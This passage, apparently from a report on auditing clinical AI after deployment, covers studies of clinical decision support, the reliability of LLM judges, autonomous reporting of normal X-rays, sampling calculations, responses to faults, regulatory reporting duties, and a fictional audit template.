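A falling rate doesn't prove that care improved, because the same model raises the alert and checks whether the clinician has dealt with it. A clinician could learn to write notes that clear the alert without improving care. Independent physicians therefore rated a random sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had it. This is much better evidence than the alerts alone. However, the physicians saw only the notes,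 and OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and helped write it.

The physicians also found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits where the AI's last signal on the diagnosis was green, compared with 46.2% where it was red. The green visits are equivalent to agreed negatives, and an audit of red alerts alone would miss all the errors in these visits. The exact rates are uncertain because two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether the diagnosis was wrong (kappa 0.23).

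*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a later randomised trial, tested whether patients did better when clinicians used the tool. In the trial, 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients with or without it. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients with the AI and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The AI group's notes were clearly better, so an audit of the notes alone would have made the tool look better than the patients' outcomes did.

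Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged the AI's advice and the clinician's response separately. They rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases. Other hospitals could copy this approach and add some green and yellow cases.

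### Language models as judges

Physicians cannot review everything a language model writes. Penda's tool, for example, made more than 8,000 model calls a day. A second language model can act as a judge, grading another system's output against written criteria. In a disagreement audit, the judge could receive the patient's record, the clinician's text and the AI's text, and decide for each finding whether the two texts conflict and how much the conflict matters. It should also quote the relevant lines so that a reviewer can check its answer quickly.

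Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the Kenyan visits. GPT-4.1's ratings of whether the clinician had made an error in taking the patient's history agreed with the physicians' ratings slightly more than two physicians' ratings agreed with each other (kappa 0.28 against 0.26). This is weak evidence that the model rates well, because the physicians agreed so little. GPT-4.1's ratings also showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors with AI Consult, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. One possible reason is that language models tend to give higher ratings to text from their own model family, and AI Consult also ran on an OpenAI model.

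Judges can miss difficult errors too. *RadCoT* tested a method for finding mistakes in radiology reports, and the method still missed about a quarter of complex interpretation errors. The test reports contained more errors than ordinary reports do, so a larger share of the method's warnings would be false in routine use.

### Correct diagnoses reached by unsafe steps

An AI can reach the right diagnosis after recommending something dangerous. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, November 2026) replayed 300 cases in stages to seven AI systems. The cases were 96 heart patients from a Chinese hospital, 96 from the US database MIMIC-IV and 108 teaching cases from the ASCENT collection. At each stage, the AI saw only the evidence available by then and had to recommend tests, treatment and whether to send the patient home. The answers did not affect any real patient's care.

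The language model Qwen3.8-27B scored every decision for clinical validity and potential harm. Three people with clinical backgrounds then scored each decision in a sample of 300 complete runs, and senior physicians settled their larger differences. The researchers weighted the human scores to represent all the runs, as an auditor weights a sample of agreed negatives.

Among the Chinese hospital runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included an earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm (95% interval 43–67%). The share was 76.2% for MIMIC-IV and 39.6% for ASCENT. These figures partly reflect case length, because every extra decision is another chance to make a mistake. MIMIC-IV cases averaged 5.8 decision points and ASCENT cases 2.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its hospital runs, but 35.2% of those successful runs included an earlier,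 potentially harmful decision. The most common failure across the systems was leaving out an urgent action, such as a treatment the patient needed that day.

If a paired record held only the final diagnoses, most of these runs would count as agreement. When an AI advises throughout a hospital stay, the hospital should store the AI's recommendations and the clinician's plan at each decision, and count omissions as well as wrong actions.

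The judge was much better at assessing diagnoses than at assessing harm:

| Question | Agreement between judge and clinicians (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Is the final diagnosis acceptable? | 0.54 |
| Is the decision clinically unacceptable? | 0.28 |
| Could the decision cause moderate or severe harm? | 0.21 |

The judge called 50.0% of decisions potentially harmful and the clinicians 23.5%, so an audit that relied on the judge would have reported more than twice the clinicians' rate. People also find it hard to agree on harm. When ten annotators rated the same 50 errors in a pilot, their kappa for moderate or severe harm was only 0.16. An auditor should therefore publish the definition of harm along with the rate.

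Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when someone corrects the AI. They took 150 runs up to the AI's first serious error and continued each one with different feedback:

| Result | "Rejected, please reconsider" | Correction with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| AI fixed the error at the next decision | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| New, unrelated and potentially harmful problem within two decisions | 19.7% | 30.2% |

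A "disagree" button is therefore a weak safeguard if the AI keeps advising about the same patient. A written reason works much better, but the AI sometimes seemed to keep following a correction after new test results had made it out of date. The clinician also needs to check the AI's next few recommendations, and the log should link them to the correction.

### When the judge becomes part of care

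*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, November 2026) considers what happens when hospitals act on a judge's scores. It is a perspective article with no data of its own. In its main example, an AI writes a consultation note that leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. The note passes if the judge's criteria don't mention follow-up instructions. If the developers then choose the highest-scoring version of the AI, they may select one that leaves out such instructions more often. The judge's scores can then rise while the notes get worse, and the judge affects patients' care by influencing which version is used.

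The studies that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite suggest this risk is real. Across eight designs, judges were little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. In a test of a system for children's doctors, judges passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. In an audit of three commercial note-writing products, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

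Overall agreement can hide such failures, just as it can for an AI that reads scans. Suppose a judge and a panel of clinicians agree on 90 of 100 notes, and in the other ten the judge passed five unsafe notes and flagged five safe ones. The judge caught 45 of the unsafe notes if there were 50 in total, but none if there were only five.

Abou Mrad and colleagues want a report on each judge that includes:

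- The exact model, instructions, criteria and settings, which should stay fixed during testing.
- A comparison with several clinicians who applied the same criteria to the same cases without seeing the judge's scores or one another's.
- A two-by-two table for each yes-or-no criterion, with the judge's sensitivity and specificity if there is a suitable reference standard.
- A random review of cases the judge did not flag and of cases where it agreed with clinicians.

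For any change that rests on the judge's scores, they also require people independent of the judge to compare the new version with the old one on cases that nobody used during development. This is sensible, because otherwise the judge's scores would be both the reason for the change and the evidence that it worked. For the same reason, a hospital shouldn't use the same judge to choose a new prompt and to show that disagreements have fallen.

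According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, a 2026 FDA discussion paper on generative AI devices says that language models acting as adjudicators should be independent, just as human adjudicators should be. The paper also asks how to evaluate an AI that supervises another AI, but it doesn't say what evidence would be needed for a change selected by a judge.

### AI that reports normal scans alone

Some products are designed to report scans they classify as clearly normal and leave the rest to radiologists. Radiologists can catch the AI's false alarms when they read the remaining scans, but the hospital cannot see the AI's misses because nobody looks at the cleared scans again unless the patient comes back.

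*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) concludes that UK radiation rules currently prohibit the practice because a human operator must sign off every report. It adds that data protection law would probably require hospitals to let patients opt out. In the European Union, Oxipit received a CE mark, which permits sale there, for an AI that autonomously reports chest X-rays with no abnormality. Vara received a similar approval for breast screening, announced in September 2026 (The Next Web, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*).

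Monitoring was central to the second approval. In AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, Vara describes a system that sets the AI's threshold at each site and monitors changes in mammography equipment and daily performance. These signals can warn of a change, but they don't show how many cancers the AI missed. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists report a random selection of the scans that the AI marked normal.

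A large trial shows how much the reported miss rate depends on the denominator. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) ran a commercial AI in shadow mode on 63,083 X-rays at five NHS sites for a year. The AI called 12,422 of them normal. Experts reviewed its disagreements with radiologists' reports and found 31 clinically significant misses. The trial's summary gives the miss rate as 0.05%, which is 31 out of all 63,083 X-rays. But radiologists would still have read the X-rays that the AI called abnormal. The risk for a patient whose X-ray only the AI reads is 31 out of 12,422, or 0.25%, about one in 400. The true figure could be higher, because the experts did not look for findings that both the AI and the radiologist had missed.

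The definition of a miss matters even more. About 6% of the X-rays that the AI called normal were counted as abnormal based on the radiologists' reports, partly because software had misread some of the reports. Most of the real disagreements were not clinically significant. Nash and colleagues note that there is no standard definition of a normal chest X-ray. A hospital should therefore write down which findings would count as a miss before the audit starts.

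An AI can have a low miss rate among the scans it clears and still miss much of the disease. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes an emergency department sample of 346 chest X-rays, four of which showed a pneumothorax. The AI missed one of the four, yet 99.7% of its negative results were correct. The hospital should also estimate sensitivity, by combining the weighted misses from the random sample with the findings that radiologists confirm on the other scans.

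### How many cleared scans to read

Suppose a hospital wants evidence that the AI misses a significant finding on fewer than one in 1,000 of the scans it clears. By the 3/*n* rule given earlier, the hospital would have to check a random sample of 3,000 cleared scans and find no misses. If the true miss rate were one in 1,000, the chance of finding none would be 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5%.

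Each miss in the sample raises the number of scans needed for the same limit:

| Misses found | Cleared scans needed for an upper limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,750 |

The hospital has to fix the sample size in advance. If it kept reading until the result looked good enough, the limit would no longer be valid.

Even a good AI may fail this test. If its true miss rate were 0.05%, half the limit, a sample of 3,000 would have a 22% chance of containing no misses. To have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 0.1%, the hospital would need to read more than 19,000 cleared scans, which would take over 300 hours at a minute each. In the trial by Storey and colleagues, the AI cleared about 2,500 X-rays per site in a year. A site that read all of them would still not reach 3,000, and the AI would have saved it no reading.

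Several hospitals can pool their samples, but they should also report each site's results, because an average could hide a failure at a site with an unusual scanner. Smaller samples are still useful for detecting a poor AI. If the true miss rate were 0.25%, a sample of 1,200 scans would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one miss.

These calculations assume that the radiologists who read the sample notice everything the AI missed. If they notice only 70%, finding no misses in 3,000 scans gives an upper limit on the miss rate of about 0.14% instead of 0.1%. If the sampled scans were mixed, unmarked, into the ordinary worklist, radiologists wouldn't know which ones the AI had cleared, so they wouldn't read those less carefully. This would also keep them in practice at recognising normal scans, a skill Nash and colleagues fear they could lose if they saw mostly abnormal ones. The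 hospital should also check cancer registries for all the patients whose scans the AI cleared.

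## Acting on what an audit finds

Suppose an audit shows that an AI misses a third of pneumothoraces in patients who are lying flat. The finding helps patients only once the department changes how it uses the AI, which could mean anything from notifying staff to removing the product. The choice depends on how strong the evidence is, how badly an error could hurt a patient, and whether anyone can recognise the risky cases in advance.

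### Responses, from mildest to most severe

| Response | Evidence that justifies it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Warn users | A plausible pattern, even from a few errors | The department's AI lead |
| Exclude a patient group or scanner | A much higher error rate in a fresh sample, or an exclusion in the manufacturer's instructions | The AI lead, with the IT staff who control which scans reach the AI |
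| Change the threshold | Scores that rank cases well, with a cut-off in the wrong place | The department and the manufacturer together |
| Add a second human check | Serious findings that clinicians miss and a second reader catches | The head of department, who has to find the staff |
| Suspend the tool | A credible risk of serious harm, even if the cause is unknown | A named senior clinician on every shift |
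| Withdraw the tool | A fault that persists after a fix, or too little benefit to outweigh the errors | The hospital's clinical governance committee |

A warning takes almost no effort to issue, so it needs little evidence. Three errors on six abnormal hips, as in the hip-fracture audit, are enough. The warning should name the kind of case the AI gets wrong and appear on screen with the AI's result, because new staff won't have seen warnings emailed before they joined. A vague notice that the AI "may be inaccurate" could make clinicians ignore its correct flags too. Hodder (2025) suggests collecting an AI's misreadings for teaching sessions, in which trainees explain why they agree or disagree with each one.

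Excluding a type of case works only if software or staff can identify those cases before the AI runs. An image file normally records the scanner model and the patient's age, but it often doesn't record whether the patient was lying flat for a chest X-ray.

A new threshold can fix a tool that still ranks X-rays well, like the hip-fracture AI at Stanford. But a hospital that changes settings beyond what the instructions allow may take on some of the manufacturer's legal duties.

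A hospital can suspend an AI tool on weaker evidence than it would need to withdraw it, because suspension is easy to reverse. But patients lose any benefit the tool was providing during a suspension. The hospital should keep a suspended tool running in shadow mode to continue gathering evidence, and tell staff that urgent scans no longer move up the list automatically.

Marcus Schabacker, who runs the US patient safety nonprofit ECRI, told a conference in November 2026 that hospitals should decide who has authority over a tool before introducing it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) separates three decisions: overriding one result, suspending the tool across a unit, and bringing it back. Any clinician should be able to override a result. The decision to restart the tool is best left to people who did not choose it, because those who bought it have a reason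 to want it back.

### The hypothetical case of a child's brain scan

In the Royal College of Radiologists' hypothetical case, described earlier, a child with a brain bleed waits hours for a report because the AI that prioritises urgent head scans is only for adults. The fictional department keeps the AI for adults, since withdrawing it would slow the care of adults with bleeds without helping children. It also has its reporting system move every child's head CT to the top of the list, whether or not anything looks abnormal. Some adults will wait slightly longer behind a healthy child, which is a small drawback where few children have head scans.

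The AI had always excluded children, but nobody had arranged another way to prioritise their scans. A hospital that excludes any group therefore has to decide how to prioritise those patients' urgent scans, and tell staff that the AI is not checking them. The College also recommends that radiographers report critical findings directly to a radiologist.

Hospitals may not know which groups a product excludes. The College cites a study that found that, for 41% of radiology AI devices, it was unclear whether the device was suitable for children. It advises getting written confirmation from the vendor.

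### Setting triggers before the audit

The College suggests that a rise in disagreements or a fall in sensitivity could lead to closer monitoring, extra sampling or temporary suspension. It leaves the exact triggers to each department's governance meetings.

Departments should write these triggers down before anyone sees the results. Afterwards, the manager who bought the AI and the radiologist who dislikes it will each find reasons for the decision they already wanted, because an audit with twenty subgroups will usually contain some evidence for either choice. A written trigger also saves the weeks a committee might spend deciding whether a result is bad enough to matter.

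A trigger has to specify whether it applies to the estimate or to one of the limits of its 95% interval. Suppose the rule is to suspend the AI if its sensitivity is below 75%. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, the estimate was 80.3% and the interval ran from 69% to 83%. A department that used the lower limit would suspend an AI whose true sensitivity was 80%, while one that used the upper limit would keep a bad AI until the known misses alone showed that its sensitivity was below 75%. A reasonable compromise is to review more agreed negatives if the lower limit is below 75%, and to suspend the AI if the estimate is below 75%.

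If a patient dies or suffers serious harm and an AI error may have contributed, someone should review the tool's use on the same day, without waiting for statistics. Staff complaints also deserve a response. Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI's Patient Safety Challenge List* reports that ECRI advises hospitals to encourage staff to speak up about AI problems and then to investigate those problems.

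No list of triggers will cover every case. The people in charge should be free to act more strictly than the list requires, but should have to explain in writing if they act less strictly.

### Patients already affected

A reviewer who finds a missed diagnosis has to tell the patient's doctor straight away, even if the audit is unfinished. If the miss is part of a pattern, the hospital should also consider searching older cases of the same kind. Searching makes sense for lung nodules, which may still be treatable a year later, but much less for small pneumothoraces, most of which will have healed. In England, a legal duty of candour requires hospitals to tell patients and apologise when an incident in their care has caused significant harm.

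### Testing whether a fix worked

Improvement after a fix may be partly luck. If an unusually bad quarter prompted the fix, the next quarter would probably have looked better anyway.

Running the old and new versions on the same X-rays removes most of that problem. Suppose the old version missed 25 of 70 pneumothoraces in patients lying flat. The new version finds 15 of those 25 but misses three of the 45 that the old version found. It therefore misses 13 of the 70, or 19%, compared with 36% before. If the versions were equally good, a split as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur less than 1% of the time. A department that reran only the 25 failures would not find the three new misses.

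The comparison is worthless if the manufacturer used those 70 X-rays to retrain the AI. A hospital should describe the whole pattern to the manufacturer but hold back some of the images for testing.

The disagreement rate is a dangerous measure of success, because the easiest way to reduce it is to make the AI copy the local clinicians. Suppose that, in the 10,000-scan example, the manufacturer retrained the AI on the clinician's reports until it gave the same answer every time:

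| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 545 | 0 |
| AI sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
| AI specificity | 96% | 99% |
| Findings detected by either (of 500) | 480 | 450 |

The AI has become useless as a second reader, even though every measure of it has improved. Clinicians and the AI now both miss the 30 findings that only the AI used to detect, and an audit of disagreements would have nothing to review. A retest should therefore count the confirmed findings that clinicians miss and the AI still detects. If the manufacturer retrains the AI on local cases, the labels should come from pathology, follow-up or expert review, not just the original reports.

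According to the Royal College of Radiologists, the AI recalibrated after the mammography upgrade described earlier stayed highly sensitive both to cancers found at screening and to interval cancers. This is a better test than agreement with human readers, because an AI that copied their decisions would have missed the interval cancers.

Fixes that don't change the software also need testing. A warning to clinicians has worked if they reject more of the AI's wrong answers in the cases it covers without rejecting more of its right ones. After an exclusion, staff can check that no excluded scans still reach the AI and that those patients' reports are not arriving later than before.

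### Where to report a fault

| Route | What to send | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Device identifier, software version, threshold, error logs, sample images and the reviewers' verdicts | It investigates and may have to notify the regulator |
| Yellow Card (UK) | Any event in which the AI harmed or nearly harmed a patient, or affected diagnosis or treatment | The UK regulator can compare it with reports from other hospitals |
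| FDA (US) | Deaths and, in some cases, serious injuries by law; other faults voluntarily | The US regulator can look for similar events and require action |
| Assess-AI | AI results and final radiology reports, sent routinely | The registry detects discrepancies between the AI and radiologists |
| ECRI | Errors, malfunctions and near misses | ECRI investigates, replies to the sender and may issue a hazard report |

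Assess-AI, the radiology registry described earlier, does not replace an incident report. The other reporting routes overlap, so a hospital may need to use several for one event. The Royal College of Radiologists advises hospitals to report incidents themselves, whatever the vendor does, and to share audit findings with other NHS sites. The College's AI registry shows which trusts use the same product.

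The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, runs the Yellow Card scheme. *AI in healthcare*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, reports that many clinicians do not know the scheme already covers AI devices.

In the US, ECRI expanded its confidential reporting network in 2026 to include AI errors, whether or not they reached a patient. It also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 35% were unsure whether they had. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The tools included note-writing software and chatbots, so the figures are not error rates for diagnostic AI. The share who were unsure suggests that many hospitals are not checking for AI errors.

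### Legal duties

In Great Britain, manufacturers must maintain a surveillance system suited to the device's risk. According to Digital Health's *MHRA issues guidance on medical device surveillance regulation* (2025), they have two days to report a serious public health threat and ten to report a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in a patient's health. They have 15 days to report other serious incidents. MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements* also covers trends, so a series of minor errors may become reportable even if no single error is.

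These rules took effect on 16 June 2025, according to MHRA's *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024*, although the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance gives the date as October 2024. They don't cover AI that a hospital builds for its own use, which has separate guidance, or apply in Northern Ireland, which follows EU device rules.

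The regulations make the manufacturer, not the hospital, responsible for reporting. NHS hospitals in England have to follow DCB0160, a standard for managing the clinical risks of health software. The College interprets this standard as requiring them to check that the manufacturer's surveillance system is adequate.

A UK national commission recommended in September 2026 that contracts set out each side's risk controls, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", as HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports. It also proposed improving the Yellow Card scheme and fining manufacturers that break the rules. The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October, but this does not make them law. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led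 AI Commission* (2026) gives December 2026 as the deadline for draft guidance on changes to AI devices and spring 2027 for a full timetable.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation gives manufacturers the same deadlines of two, ten and 15 days, though a proposed revision could change them. Hospitals' duties depend on national law. Germany, for example, requires professional users to report suspected serious incidents. Article 26 of the AI Act will add an EU-wide duty. If a hospital has reason to think that a high-risk AI presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it will have to tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the AI. For most diagnostic AI, this duty and the logging duties are due to begin on 2 August 2028.

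Part 803 of the federal device regulations already requires US hospitals to notify both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days when a device may have caused or contributed to a death. Hospitals must report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they don't know who the manufacturer is. Manufacturers usually have 30 calendar days to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again, but only five working days if the event requires urgent action to protect the public.

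US hospitals therefore have no federal duty to report a pattern of misses that has not seriously harmed anyone, and the FDA would learn of it from a hospital only through a voluntary report. Health Data Management reports that ECRI has an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use, and that it is looking for hospitals to take part.

Meeting these duties does not settle who is liable. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* warns that accountability for substandard care may extend to the developer and the hospital as well as the clinician.

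### Staff time and small hospitals

In *Sharp focus*, Harvey (2026) argues that monitoring after approval will benefit patients only if it is properly enforced and funded. Auditing one finding would cost roughly £13,000 a year. Two experts who each spend a minute on 740 X-rays a quarter would need about 100 hours a year between them, at an assumed £100 an hour, and an analyst would need another 80 hours at an assumed £40 an hour.

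In a department with 40,000 chest X-rays a year, those 100 expert hours amount to nine seconds per X-ray. AI often saves less reading time than that, so the audit could take more of the radiologists' time than the AI saves. A department can still justify spending that time if the AI improves diagnosis, but it doesn't have time to fully audit every finding. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends regular review of high-risk uses, such as pneumothorax, and lighter monitoring elsewhere.

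The College also suggests, optimistically, that targeted manual review can give small sites "equivalent assurance" on a smaller scale. If a hospital has 20 pneumothoraces in a quarter and its AI misses three, the true miss rate could be from 3% to 38%. If five such hospitals pooled their results and found 15 misses among 100 pneumothoraces, the range could narrow to about 9–24%, provided they used the same AI version and definitions.

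A small hospital can take several useful steps without new software. It can name someone with authority to switch the AI off, review every AI-positive X-ray for a few weeks each year, and run a fixed set of known cases after each update. It can exchange reviewers with a neighbouring hospital, which also spares staff from judging close colleagues. It can also ask the manufacturer, preferably in the contract, to pass on faults reported by other customers.

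### A one-page audit report

All entries in this template are fictional. The hospital reviewed more cases than in the quarterly plan given earlier.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | Product A, version 3.2.1; threshold 0.50 for pneumothorax |
| Period | 1 July to 30 September 2026 |
| Cases | 10,000 chest X-rays analysed; another 42 failed or never reached the AI |
| What readers saw | AI result on screen before the report was signed |
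| Disagreements | 300 (3.0%): 240 positive only by AI, 60 only by report; both within control limits |
| Cases reviewed | All 240 and 60 disagreements; all 140 agreed positives; all 100 suspicious agreed negatives; random 200 of the other 9,460 agreed negatives |
| Reviewers | Two radiologists, unaware of the AI result and report; a third settled 31 cases |
| Undecided | 4 AI-only cases, counted as negative; counting them as positive would raise sensitivity to 84.3% |
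| Confirmed pneumothoraces | 200: 138 found by both, 30 by AI only, 28 by report only, 4 by neither |
| Positive predictive value | 168 of 380 (44%) |
| Specificity | 97.8% |
| Sensitivity | 84% (168 of 200). The random sample contained no misses, but there could still be up to 142 among the 9,460, which would make sensitivity 49% |
| Failure pattern | Patient lying flat: 25 of 70 missed (36%, 95% interval 26–47%). Upright: 7 of 130 (5%). Previous audit found the same pattern |
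| Triggers set on 1 June | Exclude a group if the lower limit of its miss rate in a fresh sample is above 20%: **met**. Suspend if estimated sensitivity is below 70%: **not met** |
| Decision | From 19 October, radiographers record position and the AI skips patients lying flat. Their X-rays go to the top of the reporting list, marked "not checked by AI" |
| Drawback | Radiologists lose the AI's correct flags, which it gave for 45 of the 70 |
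| Decided by | AI lead and head of radiology, 12 October |
| Patients | Reviewers told the doctors of all 34 patients whose reports had missed a pneumothorax. One, missed by both AI and report, had needed a chest drain; the hospital has explained and apologised |
| Reports sent | Manufacturer: full pattern and 12 of the 25 missed images. Yellow Card: the patient who needed a drain |
| Retest | January 2027: confirm that no X-rays of patients lying flat reach the AI, and compare their reporting times with last quarter's. Test any new version in shadow mode on the 13 images held back and on new cases |
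| Staff time | Experts 25 hours; analyst 20 hours |
| Next audit | First quarter of 2027, with 500 random agreed negatives |
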